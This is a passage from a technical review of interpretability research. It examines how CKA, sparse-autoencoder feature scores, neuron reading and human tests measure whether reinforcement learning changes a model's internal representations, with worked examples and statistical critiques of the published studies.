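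To find which parts of a fine-tuned model its answers depended on, they gave it pairs of inputs, one intact and one spoiled. A spoiled review, for instance, had its most positive or negative words masked. They then estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would drop if a single connection between two components carried the activations from the spoiled input, and kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects. When they checked this by replacing the activations those connections carried, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

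The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. The largest changes, measured by token-by-token CKA, were in roughly the last tenth of each network. Li and colleagues describe the overall relation between the amount of change and causal importance as weak.

The study used SFT, so it doesn't show that the same is true of RL. It also measured how important each component was to the finished model, not how important the *change* in that component was. A layer may be essential both before and after training yet hardly change. To test the effect of the change, researchers could transplant layers from one checkpoint into the other, as Laubrock did, and see which transplants transfer the new ability.

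*RL's Razor* contains a similar finding about forgetting. Across hundreds of training runs with the small digit network, the size of the change in activations accounted for only 52% to 55% of the variation in how much of an earlier task the network forgot. The change in its output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, accounted for 96%. A large shift in activations can cause less forgetting than a smaller one.

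### When the score falls for the wrong reason

CKA can also drop when no relevant information has been lost. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations. For example, if one network has only the signal a, and the other has a plus an unrelated signal three times as large, CKA is 1/√82, or 0.11, even though the second network still contains everything in the first.

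Superposition causes a less obvious problem. A network is in superposition when it stores more features than it has activations, so the features must share directions. This works if only a few features are active at once. Suppose two networks each represent money, sport and weather using only two activations.

| Feature | Direction in network A | Direction in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Money | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
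| Sport | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Weather | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |

Networks A and B both represent money, sport and weather. In network A, weather overlaps with the other two features, and in network B, sport does. If the three features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA between the networks is 0.80, although they represent the same things. Two networks that have ten separate directions each and share nine of them would score higher, at 0.90, despite having less in common.

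*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general. Under similar assumptions, CKA and RSA depend only on how each network arranges its features. For two networks that arrange the same n features at random among m activations, CKA is close to m/(m + n), or about 0.09 with 10,000 features and 1,000 activations. In the paper's simulations, as in the example, pairs that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them.

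A remedy is to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder and compare those instead of the raw activations. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tried this on pairs of toy networks trained to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They scored each pair by matching the neurons of one network with those of the other. Using autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the scores sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered the score for those with 8, perhaps because the two small networks had learned different features. In pretrained vision networks, Liu and colleagues found that one network's autoencoder features usually predicted another network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. They used linear regression, so their result doesn't show how much superposition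 lowers CKA between real networks.

This is probably a minor problem when comparing a model before and after RL. The calculation for random arrangements assumes that the two networks developed their arrangements independently, but an RL-trained model starts with the arrangement of the original model. CKA also stays above 0.999, so there is hardly any drop to explain. The problem matters more for heavier training. Some of the drift that *RL's Razor* found after SFT could come from old features moving to new positions, and only a feature-by-feature comparison would show how much.

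### Networks that learn from reward alone

An older experiment reached a very different conclusion about RL. Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, trained eight kinds of vision network with the same architecture on images from the viewpoint of a simulated rodent. One was the visual system of an RL agent that controlled the rodent's body and earned rewards for climbing out of a bowl, jumping over gaps, foraging in a maze and tapping an orb twice with the right delay. Four learned from labels, such as which of these tasks an image came from. The remaining three learned without labels, for example by reconstructing the image.

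The team compared the networks at four layers using RSA and 2,048 test images. On average, the RL network was the least similar to the others, especially in the first three layers. Nearly every image produced a distinct pattern of activity in the RL network, and the patterns for two images were often uncorrelated even when other networks represented those images similarly. There was only one trained copy of the RL network, compared with three of each of the others, but copies trained the same way closely resembled each other, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the result.

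RL had to build these representations from scratch, whereas in *PRISM* and *RL's Razor* it adjusted models that had already learned from a vast amount of text. A model that can already earn rewards needs little change to its representations. The contrast suggests that the effect of RL depends heavily on what the network has already learned. It doesn't show what would happen if developers trained language models with so much RL that pretraining became a small part of their training.

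Lindsay and colleagues compared all the networks with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Although the RL network was unusual among them, it matched the recordings as well as the other networks did, or better. Untrained networks were fairly similar to many of the trained ones, so similarity to other networks doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

### Change without a direction

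The mouse comparison points to the main limit of CKA as a measure of human alignment. A score between two checkpoints measures how far the geometry has moved, but not whether it moved toward or away from people's. Suppose people represent things with two signals, a and b, and a base model has a, b and a third signal c that people don't use, all equally strong. One kind of training removes c, which brings the model closer to people, and another removes b, which takes it further away.

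| | CKA with the base model | CKA with people |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (a, b, c) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| After training that removes c | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| After training that removes b | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Both trained models are equally far from the base model, but one now matches people perfectly and the other has lost half of what it shared with them. To tell them apart, researchers would need a table of human similarity judgments for the same inputs, and would compute CKA between that table and each checkpoint.

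A very high score between checkpoints limits what such a comparison could find. Because CKA is a cosine, each score corresponds to an angle, and 0.9993 corresponds to about 2 degrees. The angle between the human table and the model can't have changed by more than that, so the model's CKA with people can't have risen or fallen by more than about 0.04. This rules out a large loss of human-like geometry for the texts and averages that *PRISM* used, whatever the human data look like. The limit applies only to geometry. In the toy network with ten faint alien directions, CKA with people falls by less than 0.001, but the share of directions that people can describe drops from 100% to 50%.

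## Automated interpretability scores for dictionary features

A geometric score such as CKA can stay high while the share of directions that people can describe falls by half, as in the toy network. To measure that share in a real network, researchers have to find the directions it uses and check whether each one has an accurate description. They usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A large model has far too many directions for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have language models write and test the descriptions.

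### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs and give the standard equations. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

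‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on most tokens. The columns of W_D have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the columns.

Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applies one of these to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder turns the model's 2,304 activations per token into 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time.

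The penalty lets an SAE undo superposition. For example, network A from the previous section stores money at (1, 0), sport at (0, 1) and weather at (0.71, 0.71). A text about the weather produces the activations (0.71, 0.71), which the SAE could reconstruct as weather at strength 1, or as money and sport at 0.71 each. The strengths add up to 1 for weather and 1.42 for money and sport, so the penalty favours weather. But the same penalty favours the wrong feature for a text about both money and sport. Its activations are (1, 1), and weather at 1.41 has a lower penalty than money and sport at 1 each.

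Karvonen and colleagues describe a related problem called feature absorption. An SAE might learn a feature for words that start with S that activates on 95% of such words. It does not activate on the other 5%, an arbitrary subset, because more specific features already cover those words. A strange feature can therefore come from the SAE instead of the model.

### Describing a feature and testing the description

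In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that many later studies use. They ran models and their SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted, to the open language model Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a short description. For example, one feature was active in "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

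The choice of passages affects the description. When the team showed only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the descriptions were often too narrow to cover weaker activations. When they sampled evenly across all activation strengths, the descriptions could become too broad to be useful.

A scorer, usually another language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages. Three versions of this test are common.

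| Test | What the scorer predicts | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The feature's strength at every token | 0 (correlation) |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | 0.5, if half the passages are active |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | 0.5, if half the passages are active |

Simulation is the oldest scoring method. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and listed the first five features in one dictionary. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. One about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, below the score of about 0 expected from an uninformative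 description.

Detection and fuzzing can give different scores to the same description. Suppose a feature is active on "return" only in financial text, but is described as "the word 'return'". The scorer will usually be right in a fuzzing test, where it sees which tokens are marked, but in a detection test it will wrongly accept a passage about a return from a holiday. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

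### What a useless description scores

The accuracy a scorer can get by guessing depends on the mix of passages. For each feature, SAEBench uses ten random passages, two where the feature is strongest, and two drawn with probability proportional to its strength. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%.

The benchmark doesn't correct for this. Its score is the plain share of correct predictions, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write as

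score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where yₘ records whether the feature is active in passage m, ŷₘ is the prediction, and 1[·] is 1 if they match and 0 if not. A description that fits none of the passages will lead a sensible scorer to answer "inactive" throughout, so it will score about 0.71.

The assumption that random passages are inactive holds for most features. In a dictionary of 65,536 features with 80 active per token, the average feature is active on 0.12% of tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that SAEBench's scoring passages are 21 tokens long. At that length, the average feature is active in at most 2.6% of random passages, and the baseline is still about 70%. A feature active on 1% of all tokens could be active in up to 21% of random passages, which would lower its baseline to 56%.

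Korznikov and colleagues instead tested each description on 50 active and 50 inactive passages, so the same description gets different scores on the two tests. The table is for a scorer that never labels an inactive passage active.

| Share of active passages the description identifies | SAEBench mix | Half active, half inactive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |

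A score of 0.86 on SAEBench sounds good, but it can mean that the description misses half the passages where the feature is active.

### Random networks

A more demanding baseline is a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (see the first section) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with itself before training, and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on every version and scored 100 features from each, mainly with fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped.

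The likely reason is that a random network still processes each token consistently. "Tuesday" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random weights turn it into another list that an SAE can pick out. The resulting feature is easy to describe because it is active on "Tuesday". This would also explain why the scores fell to chance in the control where random noise replaced the tokens, since "Tuesday" then entered as different numbers every time.

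Features like these are readable, so their high scores aren't exactly mistakes. But they are readable because people can read the input, and they provide no evidence about what the network has learned.

One partial reply to this result is that the test works better on small models. The random version of Pythia-70M scored clearly lower than the trained one, and an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap in a one-layer model. That reply doesn't help much with the models people worry about, which are far larger than these.

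The other reply is that a different measurement does separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature active only on "retreat" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on "retreat", "return", "back" and "regress" has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those layers carry more abstract features. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

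Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though. It was also high in the control with random input, where the features meant nothing. A feature could respond to many tokens whether it represents an abstract human concept or an alien one, so researchers would need to look for features with both high entropy and a good description.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In their best-known comparison, ordinary SAEs averaged an interpretability score of 0.90, while SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points averaged 0.87. If a nearly random dictionary scores almost as high as an ordinary one, a high score doesn't show that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

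"Nearly random" overstates it, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that the network uses, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training could also freely adjust the encoder, the part of the SAE that decides when each feature is active.

A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the activation thresholds and the directions used in reconstruction. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, which is clearly lower than for ordinary SAEs but still high for features with random encoder directions. Cunningham and colleagues had also found that SAE features scored higher than random directions in a trained model, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly vanished by the last one.

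Korznikov's team also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, though all four explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

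This matters for RL because the features RL adds may be active only on hard mathematics or code. An SAE trained on ordinary web text could reconstruct the model's activations well without learning those features, and the interpretability score would then omit them.

### Testing the scoring itself

Even with the same model and SAE, the score depends on how researchers run the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed four parts of the pipeline one at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They tested about 250 features per experiment in each of two language models. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59%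 of the variation, and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

They also measured how consistently the tests told features apart, using

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature),

where the variance within a feature comes from repeating the test under different conditions. Values above 0.75 count as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed (Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
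|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Fuzzing, Heap and colleagues' main test, was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Reliability can be low because a test is noisy or because all the features are about equally readable, but the rankings were unstable too. With simulation and detection, the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as expected by chance.

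The averages were steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. Comparing averages before and after RL could therefore work if the researchers keep the whole pipeline fixed, but a single test of one feature gives little information about it.

Chen found another problem, which is that a scorer can do well on some tests without reading the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores many fuzzing tests. In active passages, its software marks only tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak, an average of 1.9 tokens. In inactive passages, it marks as many tokens as are typically active at any strength, an average of 3.6. Counting the marks is therefore often enough to get the answer. On 500 features from GPT-2 small, a counting rule got 96.9% right, against 83.8% for the language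 models that had read the descriptions. (Both figures give equal weight to active and inactive passages.)

Chen gave the rule the number of marks in the inactive passages, which made its task somewhat easier. A version without this information still got 90.2% right on 500 other features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. The site's stored passages would also make a simulation test too easy. They are 17 tokens long, and the feature peaks at the ninth token in 91% of the active ones. When Chen predicted activity only at the ninth token, the average correlation was 0.73.

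However, these shortcuts don't seem to have produced the published scores. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks didn't reveal the answers, and when one of the original language models was rerun locally, its score changed by only 0.001. In simulation tests on passages cut at random points, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the right descriptions and 0.01 when given shuffled ones, so descriptions can carry real information. Chen didn't find that any published ranking was wrong. SAEBench avoids the counting problem because it shows its test passages without marks.

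Shuffling descriptions between features would also be an easy check when comparing a model before and after RL. If a feature scores as well with another feature's description as with its own, the score isn't evidence that people could understand the feature.

### What the score could show after reinforcement learning

An unchanged interpretability score after RL would be weak evidence that human concepts had survived. In the largest model Heap et al. tested, even replacing every learned weight with a random one hardly changed the score, and RL changes the weights far less.

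A fall in the score would be more informative. The control with random input shows that the score does drop when nearly all the features are impossible to describe. But RL would probably affect only some features, and an average can hide changes in a minority. Suppose the average SAEBench score is 0.90 before RL, and RL makes 5% of the features unreadable, so that they score 0.71. The average falls only to 0.89, although about 3,300 features in a dictionary of 65,536 have become unreadable.

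Sampling error could easily hide such a drop. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.12, researchers would need to test about 2,300 features from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but SAEBench tests 1,000.

Counting the features with low scores would be better than averaging, but 14 passages are too few to do this reliably in one round. A readable feature whose description gives the right answer 90% of the time will still get 10 or fewer right in about 4% of tests, assuming independent errors. In the example above, the low scorers would therefore include nearly as many readable features as unreadable ones. Testing them again on 14 new passages would remove most of the readable ones, since only about 0.2% of readable features would score that low twice.

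Researchers also have to decide which dictionary to use. A dictionary trained on the base model contains only the base model's features. In the toy network, all ten dictionary features would remain readable after RL, and the new directions would appear only as reconstruction error. Researchers should therefore report the reconstruction error for both checkpoints alongside the scores.

Training a new dictionary for each checkpoint avoids this problem, but SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. The dictionaries also have to be the same size, because Karvonen and colleagues found that larger ones generally score higher. A third option is a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models and lets researchers separately score the features that reasoning training added.

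### Reading neurons without a dictionary

In late 2026, several researchers argued that dictionaries may be unnecessary because a network's own neurons are readable. A neuron here is a unit in one of the blocks between a language model's attention layers. It adds a fixed direction to the activations it receives, with a strength that depends on the input. Interpretability researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

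In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. He split each neuron into its positive and negative activations and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

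One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its triggers unrelated because they wouldn't know that each one led to the next.

Cammarata says that the 90% depends on how strong an activation has to be to count, and on what counts as one thing. This flexibility would be a problem in a test of whether RL makes neurons less readable. If training made a neuron also respond to strange new inputs, a generous reader could call them related to the old ones and report no loss of readability.

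Other work supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what neurons add to a model's activations as well as what triggers them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

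One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows a weakness of automated scores. It adds "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's triggers mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect is the same in both cases. The automated description covers only the triggers and doesn't mention John.

SAE features can have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and compared each one's interpretability score with how well its features steered a model's writing. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering only about 65% of the time. A low score may therefore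 mean that researchers described what activates a feature when they should have described its effect on the output, and a high score doesn't show that they understand that effect.

The claim that neurons are clean remains disputed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

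Even if each neuron is readable, a model might use too many at once for anyone to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. A forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended the paper's sparsity test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons per token are needed to keep each model's predictions nearly unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

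Neurons have a practical advantage over dictionary features for comparing a model before and after RL. RL starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart in the trained model, and researchers don't have to train an SAE. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used this correspondence to compare fine-tuned models with their base versions, and found that it helped an auditor uncover behaviours that training had hidden in them. The same comparison could pick out the neurons that RL changed most. Researchers could then describe the triggers and outputs of these neurons, and score the descriptions separately from those of the thousands of unchanged neurons, which would otherwise dilute the result. They would still need to run the same test on neurons in a random network, since those may also respond to particular tokens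 and be easy to describe.

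## Asking people to interpret the features

In most automated tests, a language model stands in for the human reader. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead tested features from six vision models on people. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from the 377 online participants who passed the quality checks.

Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

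### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The team trained an SAE on one late layer of each model. To compare features with similar roles, they ran the same 559 photographs through every model and picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph.

For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active, and a synthetic image generated to activate it as much as possible. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

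Some features are active in one small spot and others across half the image, so the score for a click has to allow for this. The researchers compute p, the share of the image where the feature is no more active than at the click. They also compute p_μ, the same share for a spot with average activity. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

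A click on the most active spot scores 1, and a click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5. A click at p = 0.9 scores 0.90 if the feature is spread out and p_μ is 0.5, but 0.75 if the feature is concentrated and p_μ is 0.8, because most of the image is then nearly inactive and it is easy to click somewhere more active.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance level, but a random click scores about 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average, which is 0.50 for the first feature and 0.35 for the second. Guessing therefore scores lower on concentrated features, which strengthens the finding that people did better on models with more concentrated features.

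The descriptions get two scores. The first, computed with a version of CLIP, measures how well a description fits the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19 on this score. The second measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. CLIP is itself one of the models being tested, but the two label-trained models also came first with all six alternative scoring models.

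### Elimination in two-choice tests

In a simpler test used in earlier studies, participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses collected this way, for 767 units in nine networks.

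People can answer correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weak examples show corn and one of the new images also shows corn, the other image is probably the answer.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right more often than that for both networks tested.

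| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with nearly uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Difference as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 had the higher original accuracy, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the correction reverses the ranking. The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. ViT-B/32 also had more room to improve, and when each model's gain over its baseline is divided by the room it had, the two are practically tied, so ResNet-50 has no clear lead under either correction.

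An inflated baseline could also distort a comparison before and after RL. If training made the weak examples more alike, people could rule them out more easily, and accuracy could rise without any feature becoming clearer.

The original accuracies also depend on showing people extreme cases. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top.

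Clicking removes the second image, but it may also allow a shortcut, since someone who doesn't understand a feature can still click on the main object. Repeating the control with uninformative examples would show how well this shortcut works.

### Results for six vision models

The table gives medians, except for confidence, which is an average. Click scores are out of 100.

| | Click score | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
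|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicks and on both description scores. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score, so asking people whether they understand a feature can't replace testing whether they do.

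The descriptions separate the label-trained models from the foundation models more clearly than the clicks do. On clicks, ViT-S is level with CLIP and DINOv3, and the gap between the two label-trained models is almost as large as the gap between ViT-B and CLIP. The click scores also depend on how the researchers make the heatmaps. Rescoring the same clicks with a different method shrank ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4.

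Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This resembles the worry about RL. A more ordinary explanation is that features that help a model name things may be easier for people to name. The researchers chose features for their importance in sorting photographs into named categories, which is much closer to what ViT-S and ViT-B trained on.

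They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 for clicks and −0.60 for the fit of descriptions. Neither was significant, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.48 result runs from about −0.93 to 0.54.

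A much larger study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), did find a relationship between accuracy and interpretability. It replaced the participants in the two-choice test with a model of image similarity, whose scores correlated at 0.80 with people's. Across 835 vision models, the correlation between accuracy and interpretability was −0.54, close to the figures from the six models. The automated test may also have the elimination problem, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that weaker convolutional networks tended to be *less* interpretable. Still, a moderate negative relationship fits the data from the six models at least as well as no relationship does.

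Researchers used the same automated test on one network as it trained on labelled images. Interpretability was above chance before training, peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data, and then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that more complex detectors replaced simple ones, such as those for colours. Because interpretability can fall during supervised training too, a fall after RL would be little evidence of an effect specific to RL without an SFT model for comparison.

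### Human similarity and readable features

Colin and colleagues also compared their results with human similarity judgments, although researchers usually study these two kinds of measure separately. They used coarse judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and fine-grained ones, such as how alike two species of butterfly are.

Models that agreed more with people on the coarse judgments in THINGS, the collection behind the odd-one-out test, had more interpretable features. This agreement correlated at 0.84 with click scores and 0.85 with the fit of descriptions. For fine-grained judgments, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.26, and none were significant.

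This makes sense if readable features correspond to categories people already have. A model that groups animals together and separates them from tools may have a feature for animals, which people can easily recognise and name. The model doesn't need such a feature to represent two butterflies at the right distance from each other.

But six models are too few to establish the link. The correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.98, and a second set of coarse judgments gave correlations of 0.71 and 0.60, neither significant. Training on category labels could have made ViT-S and ViT-B more readable and more human-like in their broad groupings, without either property causing the other.

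Concentrated activity is another possible cause. It correlated even more strongly with interpretability, at 0.91 for clicks and 0.99 for the fit of descriptions, but the researchers acknowledge that six models are too few to separate the effects of such properties. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it across hundreds of units, though these were neurons rather than SAE features.

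Changing one model tests the effect of human alignment better than comparing several models does. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) gave the clicking task to 119 people, using DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that another team had fine-tuned on human similarity judgments.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with fine-grained human judgments | Click score |
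|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on human judgments | 77% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning on fine-grained judgments raised the click score by almost 16 points. This is surprising because agreement with such judgments didn't predict interpretability across the six models. One likely reason it didn't is that ordinary models vary too little in this agreement for it to predict much. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) describes the agreement as uniformly high. Fine-tuning pushed it well outside the usual range.

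But the fine-tuned features were also more concentrated and visually simpler, which may be why people could locate them. The experiment didn't include a network fine-tuned on scrambled judgments, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the judgments.

This experiment is useful for the question about RL because it compares a model before and after further training, and the human test detected the change. Like AligNet, the fine-tuning is only a partial positive control, because it made the model's representations more like people's. The 7-point gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not statistically significant, which gives a sense of the test's sensitivity.

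### Features of language models

Human tests of language-model features have been much smaller. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a person five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked for the odd one out. On 56 features from a model with 135 million parameters, people were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. For one feature in seven, they were right less than 30% of the time.

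The authors interpreted the features themselves, so outsiders would probably do worse. A language model's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.85, which supports using automated judges for ordinary text. The correlation is weak evidence for using them on specialised mathematics, where a judge and a typical reader may know very different things.

Specialised features can also pass this kind of test for superficial reasons. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran such a test on features from a model that predicts protein structures. A rule that only compared which amino acids the feature highlighted got 36.3% right, slightly more than the language-model judge's 34.3%. In mathematics, a person might likewise pick out the odd passage because it is the only one without an equals sign.

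*SAEExplainer* (2026) makes such shortcuts harder. Three people read a description of a feature and picked which of two passages with similar meanings activated it. On average, they were right for 43.67 of 50 features with the best method of writing descriptions, and for 31.67 with one of the alternatives.

### A human test before and after RL

No published study seems to have tested people on a language model's internal features before and after RL. In the closest study, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran transcripts of its games through a different model, Gemma 3, and looked for SAE features whose activity changed over training. These features therefore describe what the Qwen model wrote and did, and may miss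 changes in its own representations.

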